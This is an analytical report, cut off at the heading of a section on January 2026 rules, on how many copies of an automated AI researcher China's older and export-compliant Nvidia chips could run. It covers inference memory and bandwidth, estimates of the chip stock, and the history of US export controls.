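# How much older and export-compliant AI chips add to an automated research workforce

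## What does it take to run an AI researcher on a chip?

An automated AI researcher is an AI model that works as an agent on AI research. It writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and picks what to try next. Each running instance is a copy with its own context and output, and the owner of enough hardware can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The hardware consists of AI accelerators, specialised data-centre processors that most people in the field call chips.

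China owns many AI chips that are several years old, and many others that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, weakened so that it could keep selling there under US export rules. These chips, together with the old chips that other countries and companies hold, form the legacy stock. Running a trained model puts different demands on a chip than training one does, and the chip's memory often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Analysts usually compare AI chips by how many arithmetic operations they can perform per second, and weakened chips rank low on that measure. The legacy stock may therefore support a larger research workforce than that measure suggests. How much larger depends on how a model uses a chip as it runs.

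### How far the automation has come

OpenAI distinguishes two levels of automation (Fortune, 2026). An "automated research intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, a goal OpenAI considered met in September 2026. A full automated AI researcher could set its own research questions, and OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. The difference matters little for counting copies, since both kinds of agent occupy a chip in the same way.

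OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

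Both figures are self-reported. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, assessed Anthropic from outside and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By the same account, humans were still in control and much of the gain came from AI as an assistant. Readers cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

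### One agent, one working step

Suppose an agent has to find out why a training run went wrong overnight. It runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and the model runs on a server with eight chips. We can compare a server that uses Nvidia's H200, a full-strength chip, with one that uses the H20-3e, a version for the Chinese market. The H20-3e has the same amount of memory, the same memory speed and the same links, but can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second.

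To run the agent, the server first has to hold the model in memory. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights, the numbers set during training. At one byte per weight, they take up 671 gigabytes (GB). A chip of either type has a memory capacity of 141 GB, so the weights have to be spread over several chips. Eight chips have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 457 GB free once the weights are loaded.

The agent first reads its instructions, a few source files and the end of a log, which together might come to 20,000 tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually somewhat shorter than a word. In this phase, called prefill, the whole input is available from the start, so the model can process many tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so each token uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.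 Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 74 billion operations per token and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the whole input.

Prefill speed depends mostly on the chip's arithmetic speed, measured in operations per second. At their theoretical peak, the eight H200s would process this input in about 0.1 seconds and the eight H20-3e chips in about 0.6. Real servers take longer because they reach only part of their peak, and because this estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. But as long as arithmetic is the limit, the H20-3e chips take between six and seven times as long as the H200s.

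As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid computing them again. These results are called keys and values, and the store is called the KV cache. DeepSeek designed its attention method to keep the cache small. Meng and Pan (2026) calculate in *GQLA*, a paper on fitting attention methods to different chips, that the cache in its compact form takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer of the model. Across the model's 61 layers, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 1.4 GB for the agent's 20,000 tokens and 7 GB if its context later grows to 100,000. Models with less compact designs need far more. In *Ban the H20*, an essay arguing for tighter export controls, Somala estimates that DeepSeek's method reduces this memory use by over 90%.

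The agent then writes some reasoning, a guess at the cause, and a few lines of code to test it. This phase, called decode, produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips have to fetch the weights in use and the agent's KV cache from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can fetch. Eight chips of either kind have a combined bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so fetching 37 GB of weights takes them just under a millisecond. The arithmetic for that token would take the H20-3e server about 0.03 milliseconds. Its calculating units are therefore idle for nearly all of this phase, and the H200's much faster arithmetic makes almost no difference to how quickly the agent writes.

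Using a server for only one agent would be very wasteful, so operators have it serve many at once. In each step the server adds one token to every output stream, and the number of streams is the batch size. The server can then fetch a set of weights once and use it for every stream that needs it. Batching reduces fetching less in an MoE model, because different streams use different sub-networks, but total output still rises steeply with batch size. Each stream gets slower as the batch grows, because every step takes longer.

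KV caches limit the batch size. The 457 GB left over on the example server would hold about 65 contexts of 100,000 tokens if nothing else needed the space and the server stored each cache only once. But when operators split the attention work of one stream across all eight chips, each chip stores a full copy of the compact form of DeepSeek's cache, as Meng and Pan point out. The limit would then fall to about eight contexts.

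Chips that share a model also have to exchange partial results many times for every token. They do this over the interconnect, which consists of fast links inside a server and slower network cables between servers. If the links are too slow, the chips wait for each other. Training a large model can require linking thousands of chips this way, whereas running a group of copies requires only enough linked chips to hold the model and its caches. Somala emphasizes this difference, citing a researcher at Alibaba Cloud who says that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are collections of separate groups of chips. Somala thinks this hinders training much more than it hinders running agents.

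After writing its code, the agent calls a tool to run a test or start a small experiment. While it waits for the results, it produces no tokens, so the server can process other agents' work. But the server must either keep the waiting agent's KV cache in scarce memory, move it somewhere slower, or discard it and repeat the prefill later. When the results arrive, the agent reads them and the cycle starts again. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently like this for minutes or hours.

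Agents divide their time between reading, writing and waiting differently depending on the task. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing the software that serves models. Monitoring probably involves a lot of waiting and reading logs, but little writing. A monitoring agent would therefore depend more on a chip's arithmetic than a coding agent does, so the same chips could suit one job considerably better than the other.

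### The chips

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the H200 in 2024. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to the next one, Blackwell. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. Both use the same processor, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layered memory that sits beside the processor, and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind.

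The other chips in the table exist because of US export rules:

- **A800:** Nvidia slowed the links of the A100, because the rules of 2022 caught chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links.
- **H800:** Nvidia did the same to the H100, and left its arithmetic and memory alone.
- **H20:** after the rules of 2023 caught the H800 too, Nvidia cut the arithmetic of a Hopper chip below the new limits and kept its memory and links fast.

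The H20-3e is an H20 with larger and faster memory.

| Chip | Peak BF16 speed (trillion operations/s) | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 |
| A800 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 700 |
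| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 400 |
| H20-3e | 148 | 296 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | – |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | about 8 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Meng and Pan give the BF16 speeds and bandwidths of the H800 and H20-3e, and Somala gives the H20's memory figures. The other figures are Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of these chips, in the 80 GB variant where an older chip came in two memory sizes. Link speed is the combined speed in both directions of the fast links inside a server. The arithmetic speeds are for "dense" calculations. Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high, which apply only when half the weights are zero in a certain pattern.

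BF16 and 8-bit are number formats. Formats with fewer bits make calculation faster and use less memory, but usually cause larger rounding errors. The A100's faster 8-bit calculation works only on whole numbers, while Hopper chips also handle 8-bit numbers with a fractional part (FP8), which suit language models better. Blackwell chips can also calculate in 4 bits. IFP notes that a Hopper chip can still store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which reduces the number of bytes it has to fetch but doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

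### From chips to copies

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run follows from a simple identity:

*copies = chips × usable share × share of time given to inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy*

or, in symbols,

*N = C · u · f · r / s*

*C* is the number of chips in the stock, and *u* is the share of them that can be used, which excludes chips that have failed, lack electricity, or sit where nobody can put them to this work. The factor *f* is the share of time the owner gives to inference (running finished models). It is below one because research agents also need chips for the experiments they propose. A chip produces *r* tokens per second, averaged over its working time, including time spent on prefill. A copy consumes *s* tokens per second, averaged over its working time, including waits. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second and spends half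 its time reading or waiting has an *s* of 25.

This example uses invented round numbers. If 80% of a stock of 1,000 chips is usable, and those chips spend half their time on inference, the stock provides the equivalent of 400 chips running inference full time. If each of those produces 250 tokens per second and each copy of the AI researcher needs 25 tokens per second, the stock can run 4,000 copies. Doubling *r* raises that to 8,000.

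Data sheets don't list *s*, but OpenAI's use of agents gives some sense of the demand. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. For October, Infobae gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, with two thirds of researchers running four or more agents at once at peak times. The first figure is per workday and the second per calendar day, so they do not give a growth rate. A copy that never stops delivers three agent-workdays in 24 hours, so the October figure amounts to about 1.9 copies running around the clock for each researcher. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some of that gap reflects more agents, and some probably reflects agents that use more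 tokens each.

The two rates also depend on each other. A bigger batch raises *r* but slows every copy, so an owner who accepts slower researchers can run more of them.

Most of these terms have uncertain values but agreed meanings for any chip. The disputed term is *r*, tokens per second per chip. A common way to compare stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which weights each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. By that measure, an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 and an A100 is worth 0.32. Somala, by contrast, claims that the H20 delivers 20% more tokens per second at its peak than the H100, and that a chip one generation old might manage 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. His figures are very close to the memory bandwidth ratios in the table, which are 1.19 for the H20 against the H100 and 0.61 for the A100. They look like what one would expect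 if the chips did only decode and memory bandwidth were the only limit on its speed.

Agents also have to read, and even decoding is not always limited by bandwidth. Meng and Pan calculate that DeepSeek's compact attention needs so many operations per byte fetched, when each chip handles its own streams, that arithmetic becomes the limit on an H20-3e, while an H800 can just about keep up. Somala acknowledges that DeepSeek's method favours chips with strong arithmetic when contexts are short or of medium length. So 100,000 H20s might do the work of anywhere from 15,000 to 120,000 H100s, depending on the model and on what its agents spend their time doing.

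## Which older and export-compliant chips exist, and who holds them?

Chinese buyers legally imported about 1.9 million older and export-compliant Nvidia chips between 2020 and 2025, and more than three quarters of those were H20s. Nvidia does not publish its sales by model, so every count is an estimate. The fullest is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses legal sales figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, of roughly 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1,495,000 H20s.

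### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI calculates how many chips Nvidia shipped by estimating how much of its reported quarterly revenue came from each type of chip and dividing that by a typical price. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. Epoch puts the price that year between $10,000 and $13,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia shipped between 354,000 and 460,000 that quarter.

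The same method gives 963,000 H20s for 2024. Analysts consulted by Reuters estimated about a million, but they assumed a similar price, so their estimate is not fully independent support. Adding up the low ends of Epoch's quarterly ranges gives 1.18 million H20s in total, and adding up the high ends gives 1.89 million. The true range is probably somewhat narrower because errors in different quarters partly cancel, although a wrong price would shift several quarters in the same direction.

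Epoch had no separate revenue figures for the A800 and H800, so it inferred their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre business, which was about a fifth while the two chips were legal. Their ranges, added up in the same way, are 93,000 to 158,000 for the A800 and 94,000 to 144,000 for the H800.

The A100 figure is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of all A100s before US export controls began in October 2022. Nvidia sold about 589,000 A100s worldwide between February and September 2022, and 10 to 20% of that is only 59,000 to 118,000. Nvidia had been shipping the chip since June 2020, so earlier purchases could explain some of the gap, but Epoch's sales data don't go back that far. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e. Subtracting the other three chips leaves room for about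 70,000 A100s.

The H20 count already includes the chip's last sales. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's sales table lists 153,000 H20s for April to June 2025 and 17,000 for July to September, and ChinaTalk's total includes both. In the last quarter of H20 sales, Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China, which is about 44,000 chips at Epoch's average price, or 3% of the total.

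IDC, a market research firm, estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That is far more than Epoch's figure of 533,000 H20s for the same year. If all of IDC's cards were H20s, they would have brought in about $25 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $4.6 billion in the last big quarter of sales. More likely, IDC is counting products that Epoch leaves out, since Epoch excludes gaming cards and treats sales of lesser data-centre cards as zero. China may therefore own many weaker Nvidia cards that don't appear in ChinaTalk's tally.

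ChinaTalk's tally also includes 32,500 MI308X chips, which Nvidia's competitor AMD made for the Chinese market, and 3,000 of AMD's older MI250X chips. Together they add only about 22,000 H100e, so the calculations below exclude them.

### The same chips counted three ways

To express a mixed stock as a number of H100s, one multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's rating relative to an H100 and adds up the results:

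*E = Σ nᵢ · xᵢ / x₍H100₎*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of chips of type *i*, and *xᵢ* is the rating of one such chip. The rating can be peak 8-bit speed (which gives the usual H100e), memory bandwidth, or memory capacity. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by speed, but about 1.2 by either bandwidth or capacity. The table assumes that all A100s and A800s have 80 GB of memory.

| Chip | Number (thousands) | H100s by 8-bit speed (thousands) | H100s by bandwidth (thousands) | H100s by capacity (thousands) |
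|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198 | 62 | 118 | 198 |
| A800 | 121 | 38 | 72 | 121 |
| H800 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| H20 | 1,495 | 224 | 1,785 | 1,794 |
| **Total** | **1,931** | **441** | **2,092** | **2,230** |

The stock is equivalent to 0.44 million H100s by arithmetic speed, 2.1 million by bandwidth (4.7 times as many), and 2.2 million by capacity. The totals come from unrounded figures, so some differ by one from the sum of their column.

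The H20 accounts for about 95% of the gap between the first two totals. Without it, the stock would be worth 217,000 H100s by speed and 307,000 by bandwidth, a ratio of only 1.4. The argument that H100e undercounts China's legacy stock therefore depends mostly on the H20, and the error in the H20 count matters more than all the other errors together. The bandwidth total would be 1.7 million with the low H20 figure from above and 2.6 million with the high one.

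The doubts about the A100s affect the totals less. If China had only 59,000 of them, the bandwidth total would fall by 4% and the capacity total by 6%. Nvidia also sold an A100 with 40 GB of memory and about 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. If every A100 in China were this version, the bandwidth total would fall by about 1% and the capacity total by 4%. Any 40 GB cards among the A800s would lower both totals a little further.

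Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls H100e an imperfect proxy but defends it because the purpose of AI chips is to perform operations. ChinaTalk uses H100e for lack of a better measure, while noting that the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. But the other two totals, like the H100e total, are sums of data-sheet figures.

### China's other compute

The legally imported chips are one of four sources in ChinaTalk's estimate. Its figures are all in H100e, with 90% confidence ranges:

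| Source | Estimate (million H100e) | Range (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, including AMD chips | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

On this measure, the four Nvidia chips make up about 16% of the compute available to China. Their share of bandwidth would be larger. The smuggled chips are mostly full-strength ones, for which counts by arithmetic speed, bandwidth and memory capacity differ much less. A B200, for instance, has 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, 2.4 times the bandwidth and slightly more than twice the memory capacity. China's legal and smuggled Nvidia chips are about equal in total arithmetic speed, but the legal ones probably have several times as much total bandwidth.

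Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on guesses about how much goes undetected. Epoch made two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 chips or nearly 300,000 H100e. Over half of these chips come from one criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch then assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The two results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

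ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggling is well within that range, but news of the Supermicro case alone had raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Some smuggled chips are old. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper chips. If the rest were A100s, they included nearly 30,000 A100s.

Huawei made most of the Chinese chips. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together worth 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head follows with 470,000 weaker chips worth 70,500 H100e. These numbers are less certain than those for Nvidia. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while Epoch counts 800,000. Epoch thinks the lower figure may include only chips made entirely in China. ChinaTalk also doubts whether Chinese chips perform as well as specified.

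Supply from Chinese firms is growing quickly, from a small base. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts shipments of 2.12 million Chinese-made accelerators in 2026, up 136% in a year, with Huawei supplying over half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Rented capacity is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, and cloud providers do not disclose how much they rent to whom. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, such as a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered projects. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives only estimated bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e.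 If the true figure is near the top of that range, Chinese developers have far more compute abroad than at home.

### Chips that had not arrived by late 2026

About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on two anonymous sources. These chips are the largest possible addition to China's stock. Because they match the H100 in arithmetic speed, they would add 600,000 H100e, more than all four types of legally imported Nvidia chips now provide combined. They would equal 860,000 H100s in memory bandwidth and 1.06 million in memory capacity, which would raise the totals for those two measures by 41% and 47%.

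Some H200s have reached China. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 in the months before CNA's report, and smaller quantities came through intermediaries. The chips are scarce enough that sellers in mainland China wanted over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. CNA also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

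Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, Financial Express reports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be fewer than 100,000 H200s at around $25,000 each, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile must come from earlier quarters or still be unsold. The $2.4 billion may include some H20s, which are also Hopper chips.

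Chinese companies have also turned to a weaker card that needs no licence, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million. The card performs similarly to the RTX 6000D, an earlier product for China that buyers had considered too expensive for its performance. In September 2025, Beijing also told large companies to cancel their RTX 6000D orders, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

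Very few of the new cards exist yet. One of The Indian Express' sources expected Nvidia to deliver 5 to 10% of the cards ordered. Stockton, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, cites a later, more pessimistic Bloomberg account: several thousand cards by the end of 2026, tens of thousands over the next few months, and 700,000 by the end of 2027.

The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB of GDDR7, a graphics-card memory that is cheaper and slower than HBM. The card's exact bandwidth is unclear, but Nvidia's comparable workstation cards reach about 1.3 to 1.8 TB/s, less than half the H20's bandwidth. At those speeds, 700,000 cards would match 270,000 to 380,000 H100s by bandwidth and 735,000 by capacity. The cards could hold large models but would run them slowly, so counting by capacity overstates their usefulness.

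### Old chips outside China

Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s worldwide from early 2022 until sales ended in late 2023, according to Epoch's table. The table's quarterly ranges add up to between 690,000 and 1.16 million, excluding any chips sold in 2020 and 2021. The 896,000 are equivalent to 282,000 H100e, or 535,000 H100s by bandwidth. Subtracting either of the two estimates above for China's share leaves between 700,000 and 840,000 chips for everyone else.

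Nobody has published a breakdown of who owns Nvidia's A100s. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) own about 60% of all Nvidia AI compute, and they accounted for around half of Nvidia's AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. If they bought A100s in similar proportions, they would hold 350,000 to 500,000 of them. This is a rough guess, because most A100 sales came before the period those shares cover, and Oracle was a much smaller buyer then. The rest would belong to smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and other businesses, some of which may have already retired theirs. CoreWeave, now the largest specialised AI cloud company, had 17,000 chips of various kinds at the end of 2022, and Epoch assumes that it retired about half of them within a year.

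For the American companies, old A100s are a minor asset. They make up 1.4% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the major designers have sold. Nvidia has also shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s, not counting the versions it made for China. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, at the end of 2025 the same five companies held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch tracks. China depends more on its older chips than these companies do.

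### Idle, scattered and dead chips

All of these figures count chips sold. Epoch tries to count chips that reached customers, installed or not, and does not subtract retired ones. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips either. The usable share, *u* in the formula for copies, therefore has to come from other evidence, and there is little of it.

ChinaTalk's best-known figure for idle capacity, that only 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, is an assumption. The second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses it to estimate the size of the stock from demand. It puts all of China's inference work at 237,000 H100e running continuously. Assuming that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, this work requires 431,000 H100e, and training brings the total to 558,000. It assumes that the rest of the chips China has bought are in transit, being set up, waiting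 between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total stock of 2.8 million H100e, the same as the count from supply.

The match between the two results is weak evidence that 20% is correct. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which would give a total of 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The method also seems to allow for idle inference chips twice, once in the 55% and again in the 20%. If we divide only the compute in use by 20%, counting training as its average over the year (about 34,000 H100e), the total is about 1.4 million. If the supply count of 2.8 million is right, the same workload would occupy only about 10% of the fleet. So either a great deal of Chinese compute is idle, or ChinaTalk has underestimated demand or overestimated supply. Given the prices buyers now pay for H200 servers, it is hard to believe that much usable capacity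 is idle, though owners of idle chips may lack the power, staff or software to use them.

Small, scattered holdings of chips are easier to document in the grey market than among legal imports. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found many sellers who handled a few dozen chips a month, and a vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Groups of that size can run a large model but are of little use for training one. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's support, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

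It is also unknown how the legal chips are divided among Chinese companies. Epoch attributes them to Chinese customers as a group. If a handful of internet companies hold most of the H20s, one of them could assign hundreds of thousands of chips to research agents. But if the chips belong to many owners who need them for their own products, no single developer could assemble a workforce that large, even if China as a whole has enough memory bandwidth for it.

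## What do the export rules measure, and what do they leave out?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, sets numerical limits on a chip's specifications. Exporters need a licence to ship a chip above these limits to China, and until 2026 BIS normally presumed that it would refuse one. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to stay just within the limits then in force, so their strengths lie in specifications the rules did not cover, which until the end of 2024 included everything about a chip's memory.

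### October 2022: arithmetic and links

Under the first limits, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to be able to carry at least 600 GB/s. The A100 met both, with 624 × 8 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM, did not count towards the 600 GB/s, so the limits did not restrict memory bandwidth.

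The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so slower links were enough to exempt the A800 and H800. The H800 kept an arithmetic score of 15,832, more than three times the limit. It was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to an April 2025 essay by IFP. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely on chips of this kind, so slower links evidently did not stop a skilled team from training a large model.

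### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. Performance density replaced link speed as a parameter, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, and the arithmetic score became known as total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = peak speed (trillion operations/s) × bits per operation*

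*performance density = TPP ÷ die area (mm²)*

If a chip can calculate in several formats, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length among them. On the H20, the 16-bit and 8-bit formats both give 2,368 (148 × 16 and 296 × 8), because halving the bits doubles the speed. The rules also measure density to stop buyers from getting around a TPP limit with many small chips. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 might have a quarter of its TPP, but it would have the same density.

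A data-centre chip falls under the 2023 rule if it meets any one of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

For some of the weaker chips in this range, exporters could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence. The H20 required neither. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its die area of about 814 mm² gives a density of 2.9, which is 9% below the 3.2 threshold.

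The density is low because Nvidia disabled most of the arithmetic capacity on a full-size Hopper die, and the disabled area still counts toward the area used to calculate density. A purpose-built chip with the same TPP would need a die of at least 740 mm² to keep its density below 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Restricted by 2022 rule | Restricted by 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
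| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | no | no |

Because the rules no longer had a link condition, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s link bandwidth as the H100. Neither the TPP formula nor the density formula includes memory. The H20-3e has 47% more memory than the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth, but the same TPP and density. The H20 would still have passed with the memory of a B200, which has twice the bandwidth.

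### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024, BIS (2024) added controls on HBM, mainly to make it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips. The controls apply above a "memory bandwidth density" of 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. A licence exception covers some less advanced HBM.

This control applies to HBM sold separately but, as IFP pointed out, not to HBM that Nvidia has already packaged with a processor. The H20's 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s correspond to six HBM stacks of the same kind as the H100's five. Each stack provides about 670 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or more than 5 GB/s per mm². So Nvidia could freely ship six stacks to China on an H20 at a time when shipping one of them alone would have required a licence.

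In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, an argument IFP had made days earlier. Existing rules prohibited exporting chips for supercomputers in China, and defined a supercomputer partly by whether its 32-bit arithmetic speed reached 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) within a given volume. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million, and IFP calculated that they would have to spread them across around 500 separate data centres to stay within the rule.

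IFP's evidence was circumstantial. It inferred future use from the size of the order, and a past breach from Tencent's reports about a model that Tencent may have trained on H20s. IFP conceded that every buyer might have stayed under the limit, but thought this unlikely. The legal argument depended on arithmetic speed, even though the government used bandwidth to describe the chips it wanted to stop.

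The government did not publish its exact limits, but some became known through companies that received similar letters. That month, the Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a licence for chips with at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of link bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. The memory limit is far below the H20's 4,000 GB/s. Together, the limits would restrict every chip in the legacy stock, including the A100, which has 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

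### The argument over the H20

In July 2025 the government agreed to grant H20 licences after all, and issued the first ones in August. President Trump called the chip obsolete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as Nvidia's fourth-best product and said the US wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Nvidia argued that the H20 would not strengthen China's military and that a ban would hand the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei.

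The H20 has a low TPP but high memory bandwidth, which is how it could be 20% faster than the H100 at inference, as IFP claims. Someone who worries about China training the largest models from scratch has some reason to call the chip weak. IFP worried about inference, which it thinks has become central to developing models as well as using them. Developers now use inference to generate training data, to do reinforcement learning, and to let finished models reason at length. Somala made a similar argument in *Ban the H20*.

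Even if the H20 is good at inference, the effect of selling it depends on whether Chinese companies could replace it. In arguing for sales, Nvidia assumes that Huawei would otherwise fill the gap. IFP estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance and that Huawei might have parts for only about a million 910Cs. According to IFP, Huawei had obtained many of those parts through shell companies or stockpiled them before the HBM controls. If those estimates are right, H20 sales added a lot of inference capacity that China could not have made itself, at least for the first few years. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because losing access to American chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to put up with Huawei's early products.

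The Chinese government soon made H20 sales difficult too. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and it later discouraged companies from buying the chip. This suggests that H20s weren't indispensable to China, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because a government may accept less computing power for a while to build a domestic chip industry.

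### January 2026: a limit on memory bandwidth

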